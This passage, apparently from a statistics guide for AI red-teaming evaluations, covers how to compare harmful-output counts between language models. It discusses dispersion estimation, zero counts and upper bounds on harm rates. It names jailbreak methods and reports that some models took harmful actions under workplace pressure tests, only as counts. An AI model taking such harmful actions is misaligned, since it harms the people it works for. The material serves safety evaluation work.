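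*Power analysis for RNA-Seq differential expression studies* simulated paired counts from a bivariate model, with 5 to 25 subjects measured under two conditions, a mean of 10 and φ = 1. The bivariate model's likelihood-ratio statistic closely followed its chi-squared distribution, and its Wald statistic was slightly too large. A negative binomial mixed model, which allows for extra dispersion beyond the differences between subjects, gave likelihood-ratio statistics that were moderately too small, which reduces power. The mixed model is probably still the better choice for red teams, because the bivariate model assumes that the ratio between the two language models' expected counts is the same on every prompt. If that assumption is wrong, the test can badly overstate the significance of a difference.

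The other remedy is to work from per-prompt differences, as in Miller's paired analysis. To keep the result on the scale of δ, divide each count by its model's mean before subtracting:

eᵢ = Y_Bi/Ȳ_B − Y_Ai/Ȳ_A

SE(δ) = √[ Σeᵢ² / (M(M − 1)) ].

The eᵢ average to zero, and their spread already reflects both φ and r. With a hundred or more shared prompts, a test based on this spread is a better default than an unpaired negative binomial test. The negative binomial model is more useful when the two models received different prompts, or when there are too few prompts to estimate the spread of the eᵢ reliably and a value of φ from other data can help.

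### When one model produces no harmful outputs

If A produces no harmful outputs, Ȳ_A is zero, the log of the rate ratio is undefined, and the 1/μ_A term in the standard error is infinite. Such zero counts are no longer rare. In the tests by Bonás and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each took no harmful action in 6,480 trials. Gemini completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a separate check, so inability to use the tools does not explain its zero. Of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 models, 84 include at least one of these three.

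Statistical software often returns a Wald p-value even when every count in one group is zero. Robinson and Smyth compared a group with counts of 0 and 0 against a group with counts of 6 and 8, using φ = 0.5. The Wald p-value was 0.999, and it stayed there when they multiplied the second group's counts by 10, 100 and 1,000, because a fitted mean of zero pushes the estimated standard error towards infinity. In a large sweep, an automatic Wald test would therefore show no significant difference between a model with no harmful outputs and the most dangerous model.

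The score test avoids this failure because it uses the shared mean, which is above zero as long as either model has a harmful output. But in Robinson and Smyth's example, its z levelled off at 2.83 no matter how large the second group's counts became. This ceiling is √(2M/φ), so it is a serious limitation with two observations per group. With 159 prompts and φ = 1.10 it is 17, high enough for almost any purpose.

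A common workaround is to add a small constant to each count so that the logarithm is defined. Suppose that A has no harmful outputs over 159 prompts, B has ten, each on a different prompt, and φ is 1.10. The methods then give the following p-values.

| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Wald, no constant | undefined, or near 1 in software |
| Wald, 0.1 added to each model's total | 0.15 |
| Wald, 0.5 added to each model's total | 0.04 |
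| Wald, 1 added to each model's total | 0.02 |
| Wald, 0.5 added to every prompt's count | 0.54 |
| Score | 0.002 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0002 |
| Exact | 0.002 |

Adding a constant makes the conclusion depend on a number unrelated to the data. Adding 0.5 to every prompt's count is especially harmful because it adds 79.5 harmful outputs to each model's total, far more than the ten actually observed. In most settings of Swanson's simulations, a t-test on ln(Y + 0.5) had clearly less power than the score and likelihood-ratio tests. The likelihood-ratio test errs in the other direction here, giving a p-value about a tenth of the exact one. The score and exact tests are the sensible choices for zero counts.

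Both still depend on φ, and therefore on how B's harmful outputs are distributed across prompts. If all ten came from a single prompt, matching the mean and variance of B's counts would give a φ of about 143, and the exact p-value would rise from 0.002 to 0.16. A paired test on the raw differences gives z = 1 and p = 0.32. The paired result seems closer to the truth, since the only evidence against B comes from one prompt. A test using φ = 1.10 from a different evaluation would not have accounted for this clustering.

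Even when completions are independent, a zero count is of limited use for comparing two models. Under the null hypothesis, each harmful output is equally likely to come from either model, so the chance that all k come from the same model is 2 × 2⁻ᵏ. This is below 0.05 only when k is at least 6. GPT-5 mini took three harmful actions in its 6,480 trials, so the p-value against GPT-5.4's zero would be 0.25. If both counts are zero, they provide no evidence of a difference.

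### How high the true rate could still be

When a model produces no harmful outputs, an upper bound on its harmful-output rate is often more informative than a test. If n independent completions are all harmless, the exact 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to 520 prompts with one completion each and gets a bound of 0.57 per cent.

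Whether zero harmful outputs in 520 tries is reassuring depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 1 per cent would produce this result only 0.5 per cent of the time. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent the chance is 59 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it is 95 per cent. Keeping the chance below 5 per cent takes 299 independent prompts for a rate of 1 per cent, 2,995 for 0.1 per cent and 29,956 for 0.01 per cent.

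Kaur also measures how strongly a clean result supports one rate over another. Zero harmful outputs in 520 is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1 per cent as at 0.05 per cent, so it hardly favours either rate. It is only about 0.07 times as likely at 1 per cent as at 0.5 per cent, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even one harmful output in 520 would favour 0.5 per cent, because a model with a 1 per cent rate would produce about five. Against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, Kaur argues that clean results are quite informative about common harms, though they are much less so about rare ones.

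Repeated completions to the same prompts weaken the bound, because they are not independent. Under the negative binomial model, the probability that all M prompts have a count of zero is (1 + φμ)^(−M/φ). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for μ gives

upper bound on μ = (0.05^(−φ/M) − 1)/φ.

For 159 prompts with 100 completions each, the bound on the mean harmful-output rate is 0.019 per cent if φ is 1.10 and 0.097 per cent if φ is 143. A set of zeros contains no information about φ, so the analyst has to get it from another source or use a bound that doesn't depend on it. The only bound that holds for any pattern of rates treats each prompt, rather than each completion, as one observation. That bound is 1.9 per cent, because if that share of all prompts nearly always produced harmful output, a set of 159 would still include none of them 5 per cent of the time.

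The same problem affects the three models with zero counts in the workplace tests. Treating their 6,480 trials as independent gives an upper bound of 0.046 per cent. But the trials come from only 108 scenarios, each with 60 variants that differ in language and kind of pressure. If only the scenarios count as independent, the bound is 2.7 per cent.

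## Estimating the dispersion by moments and by maximum likelihood

An analyst can estimate φ from the counts by the method of moments, which takes one line of arithmetic, or by maximum likelihood, which takes a numerical search. Statisticians have mostly judged these methods by how close they come to the true φ. A significance test needs a good estimate of the variance of the counts, which is a slightly different criterion, and the moment estimate meets it better than its reputation suggests.

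### The moment estimate

Let Ȳ be the mean of one model's M counts and S² their sample variance, which is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by M − 1. Under the negative binomial model the variance is μ + φμ². Putting Ȳ in place of μ and S² in place of the variance gives S² = Ȳ + φȲ², so

φ̂ = (S² − Ȳ)/Ȳ².

The numerator is the variance that remains after subtracting what a Poisson distribution would produce.

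Suppose ten prompts have harmful-output counts of 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 18. Their mean is 5. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 294, so S² is 294/9, or 32.7, and φ̂ is (32.7 − 5)/25, or 1.11.

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood picks the μ and φ under which the observed counts are most probable. In the form that Kenne Pagui and colleagues use, and leaving out a term that contains neither parameter, the logarithm of that probability is

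ℓ(μ, φ) = Σᵢ [ Σⱼ ln(1 + φj) + Yᵢ ln(μ/(1 + φμ)) − (1/φ) ln(1 + φμ) ],

where j runs from 0 to Yᵢ − 1. If every prompt gets the same number of completions, the best value of μ is Ȳ whatever φ is.

φ is harder to find. Setting the slope of ℓ to zero gives an equation that can't be solved algebraically, because φ appears inside a logarithm and in a separate fraction for each value of j up to the largest count. Software therefore starts from a guess, moves φ by the slope at that point divided by the Fisher information, and repeats until φ stops changing. For the ten counts above, one step from the moment estimate of 1.11 gives 1.15, and further steps barely change it.

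The two methods give different weight to large counts. The count of 18 contributes 169 of the total 294 in the sum of squared deviations. Without it, the moment estimate falls from 1.11 to 0.77, while the maximum-likelihood estimate falls less, from 1.15 to 0.85.

Very small samples make both methods erratic. *Bayesian Estimation of Negative Binomial Parameters with Applications to RNA-Seq Data* (León-Novelo, Fuentes and Emerson, 2015) gives examples with sets of five counts. Changing two of the counts, from 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 to 2, 3, 4, 2 and 12, raises the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dispersion from zero to 0.33 and the moment estimate from 0.05 to 0.62.

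### Corrections for bias

Like the maximum likelihood estimate, the moment estimate tends to be too low in small samples. Dividing by M − 1 makes S² unbiased, but the moment estimate also divides by Ȳ², and samples with a high variance usually have a high mean too. To second order, the relative bias of the moment estimate is about −(1/μ + φ)/M. With μ = 5.36 and φ = 1.10, the estimate is on average about 1 per cent too low for 159 prompts and 10 per cent too low for 13.

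Several methods reduce the bias of maximum likelihood. Kenne Pagui and colleagues add a small term to the slope of the log-likelihood before solving for φ. The first version of the term removes most of the average error, and the second makes the estimate about equally likely to be too high or too low. Both also help the search converge. In 10,000 simulated samples of 20 counts with a mean of 2 and φ = 0.5, the ordinary search failed to converge 163 times, not counting samples whose variance was below their mean. The search failed twice with the first version and never with the second.

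Robinson and Smyth use a conditional likelihood, the probability of the individual counts given their total. For any fixed φ, the total contains all the information about μ, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate μ. Robinson and Smyth compare this with a quasi-likelihood estimate, the value of φ that makes the deviance equal M − 1. The deviance is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the fitted model and one that matches every count exactly. Their "pseudo-likelihood" estimate instead makes the sum of the squared standardised distances equal M − 1, and it is the same as the moment estimate when every prompt has the same n.

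The ten counts give a fair idea of how far the methods can disagree.

| Method | How it chooses φ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Moments | Matches the sample variance | 1.11 |
| Maximum likelihood | Makes the counts most probable | 1.15 |
| Conditional likelihood | Makes the counts most probable, given a total of 50 | 1.3 |
| Quasi-likelihood | Sets the deviance to 9 | 1.6 |

### How accurate the estimates are

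Robinson and Smyth simulated gene counts with three observations each, mean counts between 2 and 40, and a φ of 0.25 or 1. With a single gene, most methods underestimated φ and none was clearly best. When they estimated one φ for 100 genes together, the maximum likelihood estimates were far too low and the moment-type estimates were also consistently low. Only their conditional method worked in all four settings. Despite their bias, maximum likelihood and the moment-type estimator placed the genes that truly differed near the top of the list about as well as the better estimators did.

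León-Novelo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per setting. They also tried a "marginal" likelihood, which averages over possible values of μ instead of using the best-fitting one. The table gives their results for a mean of 10 and a true φ of 1.11.

| Number of counts | Maximum likelihood: average (squared error) | Marginal likelihood: average (squared error) | Quasi-likelihood: average (squared error) |
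|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 (31.5) | 0.92 (1.31) | 1.89 (4.75) |
| 10 | 1.05 (0.45) | 1.03 (0.38) | 1.41 (0.72) |
| 50 | 1.09 (0.059) | 1.09 (0.058) | 1.34 (0.146) |

With three counts, the maximum likelihood estimates average above the true value only because a few are enormous; their median is 0.60. By 50 counts, maximum likelihood is almost unbiased, and the more elaborate alternatives improve on it little. The quasi-likelihood estimate stays about 20 per cent too high, which would make a test conservative.

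Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, studied the strongly overdispersed counts that arise when a few infected people cause most new infections. These resemble red-teaming counts more closely than most simulated data do. Lloyd-Smith drew 10,000 data sets for each combination of three means (0.5, 1 and 3), values of φ from 0.1 to 10, and 10, 30, 100 or 300 observations. Ten observations gave unreliable estimates. With 30, the median estimate was nearly right, but many samples still gave estimates well below the true φ. With 100, the estimates were accurate when φ was at least 1. The usual 90 per cent intervals for φ contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time, and most of those that missed it were too low. Small samples often lack the rare very large counts, so they tend to understate the dispersion.

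Lloyd-Smith also describes an earlier study by Gregory and Woolhouse of moment estimates with φ = 2.5. In small samples, their estimates of φ were too low by an amount that hardly changed as the mean rose from 1.25 to 160. The expansion above predicts this because 1/μ is small compared with φ over most of that range.

Two of Lloyd-Smith's results on faulty data apply directly to red teaming. If a judge misses each harmful completion with the same probability, the mean falls but φ does not change, so φ̂ only becomes a little noisier. If the red team discards some of the prompts that produced no harmful outputs, perhaps because they looked broken, φ̂ is too low however many prompts remain.

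None of these simulations directly compares the precision of moments and maximum likelihood at the size of a typical red-teaming set, but large-sample formulas do. The variances in Nkingi and Vrbik (2016), in *Confidence Regions for Parameters of Negative Binomial Distribution*, imply that the moment estimate has a variance of about

Var(φ̂) = 2(1 + φ)(1 + φμ)² / (Mμ²).

For μ = 5.36, φ = 1.10 and 159 prompts, the moment estimate of φ has a standard error of 0.21. The maximum likelihood estimate has a standard error of 0.15, calculated from the Fisher information, so it would need only 53 per cent as many prompts to reach the same precision. This percentage is the efficiency of the moment estimate, and it is about 82 per cent with ten completions per prompt and about 40 per cent with a thousand.

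Maximum likelihood's advantage matters less in the test, which uses φ̂ only to calculate a standard error. Averaging over two models and taking a square root reduces the typical error in the standard error of δ to about 6 per cent with moments and 4 per cent with maximum likelihood. Both errors are small compared with the difference between 0.047 and 0.127. The comparison of the two methods also assumes that the counts follow a negative binomial distribution.

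### The Wald test with moment estimates

Suppose each model has its own moment estimate. The variance of δ in the Wald test is then (1/Ȳ_A + φ̂_A)/M + (1/Ȳ_B + φ̂_B)/M. Substituting the formula for φ̂ into either term gives

1/Ȳ + φ̂ = Ȳ/Ȳ² + (S² − Ȳ)/Ȳ² = S²/Ȳ².

The Poisson part cancels exactly. For the ten counts, 1/5 + 1.107 and 32.67/25 are both 1.307. The standard error is therefore

SE(δ) = √[ S_A²/(MȲ_A²) + S_B²/(MȲ_B²) ].

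The formula no longer contains φ or anything else specific to the negative binomial distribution. It also follows from the ordinary variance of a mean, S²/M, and the rule that a small change in Ȳ changes log Ȳ by that change divided by Ȳ. The test therefore compares two log means using ordinary sample variances, and each term in the formula is the square of Miller's standard error divided by the square of the mean rate.

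With many independent prompts, the test is therefore valid whether or not the counts are negative binomial. It remains valid when counts are capped at n completions and when a second group of prompts nearly always succeeds. The negative binomial's predictions for ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini are poor, but this would not affect a Wald test with moment estimates, because that test does not use those predictions.

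On shared prompts, the formula still omits the correlation between the two models' counts. Subtracting 2S_AB/(MȲ_AȲ_B) inside the square root, where S_AB is the sample covariance of those counts, gives the paired test based on the differences eᵢ.

Shilane and Bean (2015), in *Growth Estimators and Confidence Intervals for the Mean*, recommend estimating the variance directly wherever possible, because φ is so hard to estimate from small samples. In their simulations, ordinary 95 per cent intervals for the mean worked well at moderate sample sizes when the mean was 2 and φ was 1. With a mean of 5 and φ = 5, the intervals seemed to need 250 observations or more. With a mean of 10 and φ = 40, they contained the true mean only 86 per cent of the time even at 250 observations. Intervals for the difference between two similar models should be more accurate than these figures suggest, because equal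 amounts of skew largely cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other.

As a remedy, Shilane and Bean propose multiplying the sample mean by a factor slightly above 1, as if the sample contained a few too many zeros. This improves the interval for a single mean, but it cannot help compare two models, because the factor cancels from the rate ratio if both models get the same one.

### When the identity no longer holds

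Negative binomial regression software usually fits one φ for both models, so 1/Ȳ + φ̂ no longer equals S²/Ȳ² for each model. This need not change the estimated variance of δ when both models have the same number of prompts. The two dispersions then affect that variance only through their sum, so a shared value equal to the average of the two moment estimates gives exactly the same result as using them separately.

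Using a shared φ is riskier when the models have different numbers of prompts. Suppose model A has 30 prompts and φ = 3, model B has 300 prompts and φ = 0.5, and both have a mean count of 5. A shared φ weighted by the number of prompts would be 0.73. The standard error would then be 0.18 when it should be 0.33, and a nominal 5 per cent test would give false positives about 27 per cent of the time. If the model with more prompts had the larger φ, the test would be conservative.

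Some analysts pool both models' counts into one list before taking S², which counts any real difference between the models as dispersion. With means of 2 and 10 and φ = 0.5 for each model, the pooled list has a mean of 6 and a variance of 48, so φ̂ is 1.17 and the standard error is about 35 per cent too large. Lloyd-Smith gives the same warning about combining unlike groups. Pooling reduces power but causes no extra false positives, because equally safe models have no difference in means to inflate the variance. A score test that estimates φ from the null model, with one mean for both models, has the same weakness.

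The identity also requires the same number of completions for every prompt. Timeouts and unreadable labels often break this condition. If half the prompts have 50 completions, half have 150 and every completion has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, the raw counts give a φ̂ of about 0.25 although the prompts do not differ in their harm rate. An analyst can solve the pseudo-likelihood equation iteratively with a separate mean for each prompt, or use the rates Yᵢ/nᵢ and their sample variance. Using the rates is simpler and does not assume that the variance of the counts is μ + φμ² for every nᵢ.

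### When the sample variance is below the mean

If S² is smaller than Ȳ, the moment estimate is negative, and most software replaces it with zero. The negative binomial test then becomes the Poisson test that the analyst was trying to avoid.

Maximum likelihood does not avoid this problem. Betsch, Ebner and Nestmann (2021), in *Characterizations of Non-Normalized Discrete Probability Distributions and Their Application in Statistics*, report that its equations have a unique solution only if the sample variance, here with divisor M, exceeds the mean. Anscombe (1950) conjectured this in *Sampling Theory of the Negative Binomial and Logarithmic Series Distributions*, and others proved it in 1992. When the condition fails, the likelihood is highest at the Poisson limit. Some programs report that limit, but Shilane and Bean found that a standard R function often stops with an error instead, which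 is a nuisance in an automated sweep.

The table shows how often simulated negative binomial samples have a variance below their mean.

| Mean count | φ | Number of counts | Variance below mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 30 | 79% | Nkingi and Vrbik |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 46% | Nkingi and Vrbik |
| 0.1 | 3 | 100 | 26% | Nkingi and Vrbik |
| 0.3 | 1 | 30 | 36% | Nkingi and Vrbik |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 11% | Nkingi and Vrbik |
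| 1 | 0.21 | 50 | 27.5% | León-Novelo and colleagues |
| 1 | 1.25 | 10 | 24.5% | León-Novelo and colleagues |
| 1 | 1.25 | 50 | 0.6% | León-Novelo and colleagues |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 5.4% | Kenne Pagui and colleagues |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.4% | Kenne Pagui and colleagues |

A red team that samples 100 completions per prompt from a model with a harmful-output rate of 0.1 per cent would see a mean count of 0.1. Negative estimates of the dispersion will therefore be common for well-defended models.

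Samples with a variance below the mean are most common where assuming a Poisson distribution matters least. The Poisson variance is too small by a factor of 1 + φμ. With μ = 0.1 and φ = 1, this is only 1.1, and a Poisson test would have a false-positive rate of about 6 per cent. The error is serious when the mean is tiny and φ is very large. For a mean of 0.1 and φ = 100, the true variance is 11 times the Poisson one, yet Nkingi and Vrbik found a variance below the mean in 65 per cent of samples of 30. Nearly half of all samples of 30 with these parameters contain no events, so they don't reveal the few prompts that account for all the harm.

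Reporting 1/φ instead of φ exaggerates the problem. When S² is very close to Ȳ, φ̂ is close to zero, so its reciprocal is very large in magnitude, and it is negative if S² is below Ȳ. Betsch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 nearly Poisson counts, with φ between 0.02 and 0.05, and found that moment estimates of 1/φ regularly fell outside the possible range. They propose an estimator that searches only within that range, but the search sometimes failed to converge.

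### One or a few completions per prompt

With one completion per prompt, every count is 0 or 1. If T of the M completions are harmful, the moment estimate is exactly

φ̂ = −[M/(M − 1)] × (1 − 1/T),

which is close to −1 unless T is very small. For 20 harmful completions in 159, it is −0.96. The result would be the same if every prompt had a rate of 12.6 per cent or if 20 prompts always succeeded and the others never did.

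More generally, putting the exact variance of a prompt's count into the moment formula shows that φ̂ settles not on φ but on

φ − (1 + φ)/n.

For φ = 1.10, the estimate φ̂ is about 1.08 with 100 completions per prompt, 0.89 with ten and 0.05 with two. The shortfall comes from using Poisson instead of binomial variation within each prompt. An analyst who wants to describe the prompts, or reuse φ in an evaluation with a different n, can correct for it by computing (nφ̂ + 1)/(n − 1). The test itself needs no correction, because the lower value makes 1/μ + φ match the true variance.

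Replacing negative estimates with zero can therefore reduce the test's power. With one completion per prompt and a mean rate of 30 per cent, the unaltered estimate gives essentially the binomial test, which is calibrated when the models have separate random prompts. Setting the estimate to zero gives the Poisson test, whose false-positive rate there is about 2 per cent. A floor of −1/n, the value for prompts with identical rates, is better than zero. The two floors are practically the same with n = 100 completions per prompt, but with n = 1 the lower floor avoids the loss of power.

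### A few highly vulnerable prompts

Because S² uses squared distances from the mean, one prompt can dominate it. For example, if a set of 159 counts has a mean of 5.36 and φ̂ = 1.10, and one average prompt is changed so that all 100 of its completions are harmful, the mean rises by only 11 per cent. But φ̂ rises to 2.46, and the standard error of the log mean grows by 43 per cent.

Maximum likelihood reacts less to extreme counts than the moment estimator does. This makes it more efficient for estimating φ from truly negative binomial data, but it can be a serious fault in a significance test on real red-teaming data. In the invented model described earlier, 97 of 100 prompts have a rate of 1 per cent and three have a rate of 99 per cent. The moment estimate of φ from such a sample is about 18. Maximum likelihood gives about 3.6, because it fits the 97 ordinary prompts well and treats the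 other three as a long tail.

The smaller value describes most of the prompts better but understates the uncertainty, implying a standard error of 0.20 for the model's log mean when the true figure is 0.43. By the normal approximation, if two such models each received their own random prompts, a nominal 5 per cent test based on maximum likelihood would give false positives about a third of the time. Moment estimates avoid this problem because they reproduce the sample variance whatever its source. Maximum likelihood can also err in the other direction. For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini, matching the variance requires a φ of 1.72, but matching the 35 per cent of prompts with no harmful outputs requires about 4.6. A maximum-likelihood estimate would probably be above 1.72, which would make the test conservative.

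No estimator can account for vulnerable prompts that are missing from the sample. If 3 per cent of all prompts nearly always succeed, about 5 per cent of random sets of 100 contain none of them. A model tested on such a set appears to have a mean of about 1 and no overdispersion. It would look about four times safer than an equally safe model whose set contains the expected three, with a z of 3.1.

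### Fixing φ in advance

Some analysts choose a value of φ beforehand instead of estimating it. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed studies that repeatedly asked chatbots for recommendations and counted the brands in each answer. The code fitted negative binomial models with φ fixed at 1, the default in statsmodels, the Python package it used.

A φ of 1 is far too high for at least one of the data sets. The brand counts from Google's Gemini on a set of questions about gifts were almost exactly Poisson, with a mean of 11.76 and a variance of 11.94. With φ set to 1, the implied variance is 150, and a standard error based on it would be about 3.5 times too large. The standard errors in Żatuchin's tests may not be this far off, because the tests used generalised estimating equations, which usually calculate standard errors from the observed spread and use φ only to weight the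 data.

In another of Żatuchin's data sets, repeated answers to the same question had a variance of only 0.17 to 0.31 times their mean. Pooling answers across 250 questions raised the variance to 1.40 to 1.54 times the mean, because the questions differ.

In red teaming, fixing φ at 1 would do little harm for text augmentation on Llama, where the fitted value is 1.10. For ADV-LLM on Llama, where φ is 0.15, it would make the standard error about 2.5 times too large. For the model with three vulnerable prompts in a hundred, it would make the standard error nearly four times too small and give a false-positive rate of about 60 per cent.

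Fixing φ is more useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on its value. If models A and B had received separate prompt sets, their difference would stop being significant at the 5 per cent level once φ exceeded 0.23. Four of the five fitted values given earlier are well above that.

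## A 2025 simulation of speed, accuracy and calibration

Svensson's 2025 study, the source of the Wald standard error used above, compares moment estimates with maximum likelihood for very large numbers of tests. Svensson wrote it for genetic screens, where switching off each of 20,000 genes in turn and measuring the effect on all 20,000 gives 400 million comparisons with a control. In simulations of such data, moment estimates were as accurate as maximum likelihood, ran about 1,000 times faster and gave the best-calibrated p-values. The speed result applies almost unchanged to red teaming, but the accuracy and calibration results depend heavily on settings that differ from those of a red-teaming sweep.

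### Three methods and 10,000 problems

Each problem in the main simulation had three control counts and three treatment counts, the equivalent of testing two models on three prompts each. The task was to estimate the log mean of the control group, the log ratio δ between the groups and a single φ for both. Svensson compared three methods: maximum likelihood in statsmodels, moment estimates and a small transformer with 2.5 million parameters. The transformer learned to produce the three estimates from two sets of counts by training on simulated problems with known answers.

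For each problem, Svensson drew log φ from a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, which gives a median φ of 0.135. The true δ was exactly zero in 70 per cent of problems and came from a standard normal distribution in the rest. Each observation had a size, which is the total number of molecules counted in that sample. Sizes averaged 10,000 and varied by about 30 per cent. In red teaming, size corresponds to the number of completions n.

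Two further simulations evaluated significance tests. One checked calibration using 1,000 experiments with no real difference. The other measured power in 40,000 experiments, 1,000 for each combination of ten values of δ from 0 to 2.5 and four group sizes (3, 5, 7 and 9).

### Accuracy with six counts

Svensson published the trained transformer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The figures below come from its page there, *NB-Transformer* (Svensson, 2025), and the accompanying *NB-Transformer Accuracy Validation Script* contains the code for the comparison. Each error below is the average absolute difference between the estimate and the true value.

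| Method | Time per problem | Fits completed | Error in log mean | Error in δ | Error in log φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moments | 0.021 ms | 100% | 0.213 | 0.289 | 0.852 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.128 ms | 98.7% | 0.212 | 0.284 | 0.854 |
| Transformer | 0.076 ms | 100% | 0.202 | 0.152 | 0.477 |

Moments and maximum likelihood are about equally accurate, but neither estimates φ well, because six counts contain very little information about dispersion. An error of 0.85 in log φ means that the estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which makes the standard error of δ wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Guessing φ = 0.135 every time, without using the counts, would have given a smaller average error, 0.80.

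Svensson found the tie surprising, because a standard textbook says that the method of moments needs 10 to 30 per cent more observations to match maximum likelihood. But maximum likelihood is optimal only in large samples. With three large counts per group, its small-sample bias makes φ̂ about a third too low on average.

The low dispersion also helps the moment estimate. For large counts with φ = 0.135, the large-sample formulas imply that moments need about 19 per cent more observations than maximum likelihood, which agrees with the textbook. With φ = 1.10, the value for text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B, they need nearly three times as many. The earlier figure of 53 per cent efficiency, for 100 completions per prompt, corresponds to just under twice as many. So red teams shouldn't expect the two methods to estimate φ equally well. However, a less precise φ̂ affects the test much less when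 there are 159 prompts, as the previous section showed.

The transformer's errors are lower mostly because Svensson used the same distributions to train and test it, so it had learned that δ is usually zero and φ is usually near 0.135. Guessing δ = 0 every time would give an average error of 0.24, which is lower than that of either classical method. By a rough calculation, the lowest error any method could achieve for log φ on these problems is a little under 0.5, and the transformer is close to that.

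Having learned the training distribution would be a disadvantage in red teaming. Only about 2 per cent of the training problems had a φ above 1.10. Given six counts with a true φ of 1.10, a method that had learned this distribution would typically estimate about 0.5, and its standard error would be about a third too small. The transformer also accepts at most ten observations per group, so it couldn't analyse a normal prompt set without retraining.

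### Counts in the thousands

Harmful-output counts are small, with a mean of 5.36 for model A and often far less for well-defended models. Whether Svensson's results apply to such counts depends on how large the simulated counts were, and the published description gives conflicting evidence about their size.

Before passing a count to the transformer, Svensson divides it by the observation's size, multiplies by 10,000, adds 1 and takes a logarithm. This is a common scaling for gene data, where most genes account for a tiny share of the molecules in a sample and many counts are near 1. But the printed model sets the mean count to the observation's size times a rate, and the log of that rate comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. A typical rate is 0.37, and a typical mean count is about 3,700. In nearly a third of problems the rate is above 1, so the expected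 count for a single gene exceeds the total for the whole sample. That can't happen in a real experiment, which suggests Svensson chose the rates for a different scale.

For the accuracy comparison, the released script multiplies the rate by a size of about 10,000, as the printed model does, so most counts are in the thousands. The reported average error of 0.28 is consistent with this. With counts this large, nearly all the error in δ comes from φ, and the chosen values of φ should produce an average error of about 0.27. If the mean counts had typically been 0.37, Poisson noise alone would have pushed the typical error above 1.

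Only about one problem in 600 had a control-group mean below 10. The accuracy comparison therefore hardly tests the subtraction of Ȳ from S², the part of the moment formula that causes trouble in red teaming. With a mean of 3,700 and φ = 0.135, the Poisson part is about 0.2 per cent of the variance, so the sample variance almost never falls below the mean. It often does when the mean is 0.1, and the simulations by Nkingi and Vrbik and by León-Novelo and colleagues are a better guide to the estimate's behaviour in that case.

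The simulated data were easier than red-teaming data in other ways. Every count came from a negative binomial distribution, both groups had the same φ, and all observations were independent. The simulation did not include a ceiling of n completions, a few prompts that nearly always succeed, or two models that receive the same prompts.

### Conservative p-values from six observations

In the 1,000 experiments with no real difference, Svensson found that p-values were slightly conservative with moment estimates, substantially conservative with maximum likelihood, and most conservative with the transformer. Theory predicts the opposite for the two classical methods. The normal cut-off of 1.96 is too low for groups of three, so both should produce too many false positives, and maximum likelihood should produce even more because it underestimates φ.

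For moments, the reason may be how the study calculates S². Svensson gives two formulas for φ̂. One correctly divides by Ȳ². The other divides by the treatment group's mean, which is probably a misprint because it would give a φ̂ of about 500 for a typical problem. Neither formula shows whether S² measures the spread within each group or across all six counts.

Other software makes this choice explicit. According to documentation hosted by Quantargo, R's usual moment estimator measures distances from the fitted means, so in a two-group comparison it measures them within groups. *Method of Moments Estimation for Negative Binomial Parameters* documents another R function, which estimates a separate rate for each group and one common dispersion if the analyst names a grouping column. Otherwise, the function uses a single rate for everyone, an option meant for clinical trials in which the analyst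 isn't allowed to know who received the treatment.

With three observations per group, the choice matters a lot. The table gives approximate false-positive rates for a nominal 5 per cent Wald test when counts are large and φ is small, conditions under which the t distribution is a reasonable guide.

| Observations per group | S² across both groups | S² within groups | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
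| 3 | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| 5 | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 9 | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| 13 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 159 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Computing S² across all six counts would make the test slightly conservative, as Svensson reports. The two group means differ by chance even when the true means are equal, and the pooled variance includes that difference. A larger chance difference therefore also increases the standard error, so z can hardly ever become extreme. When δ is small, z cannot exceed √5, or about 2.24, however precise the data. With 159 prompts per model, the limit is about 17.8, and the choice of S² no longer affects calibration.

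Unequal sample sizes could also have made the moment-based test more conservative. The printed formula uses raw counts, and a 30 per cent variation in size adds about 0.09 to φ̂, which is large relative to the median of 0.135. If S² is computed within groups, this would lower the false-positive rate from 12 per cent to about 6 or 7 per cent for a typical φ. A red team that samples every prompt equally often would not get this reduction.

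The transformer's test is conservative because the model shrinks small differences towards zero, having been trained mostly on problems with no difference. The standard error formula doesn't account for this shrinkage, so the z values are too small.

Neither explanation applies to maximum likelihood, which fits separate group means, adjusts for sample size and doesn't pull δ towards zero. Small counts would explain its conservative p-values. If the mean count were 0.37, each group of three would have a total of about 1.1, and a Wald test would almost never reject, because reaching significance would take a split as uneven as 8 to 1. But Svensson states that the benchmarks used the same distributions as the training, and those produce counts in the thousands. The one-sided p-value formula mentioned earlier doesn't explain the conservative p-values either, because it would still give too many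 false positives. Their cause is therefore unsettled.

The results on Hugging Face add to the doubt. *NB-Transformer* reports a false-positive rate of 5.1 per cent and describes the p-values as well calibrated, whereas the study found that the transformer's p-values were the most conservative of the three. The results may come from different runs or versions. The page's worked example also gives a rate ratio of 0.66 for two groups whose inputs, converted back to counts, have a ratio of about 0.25, so the example is either wrong or very inaccurate.

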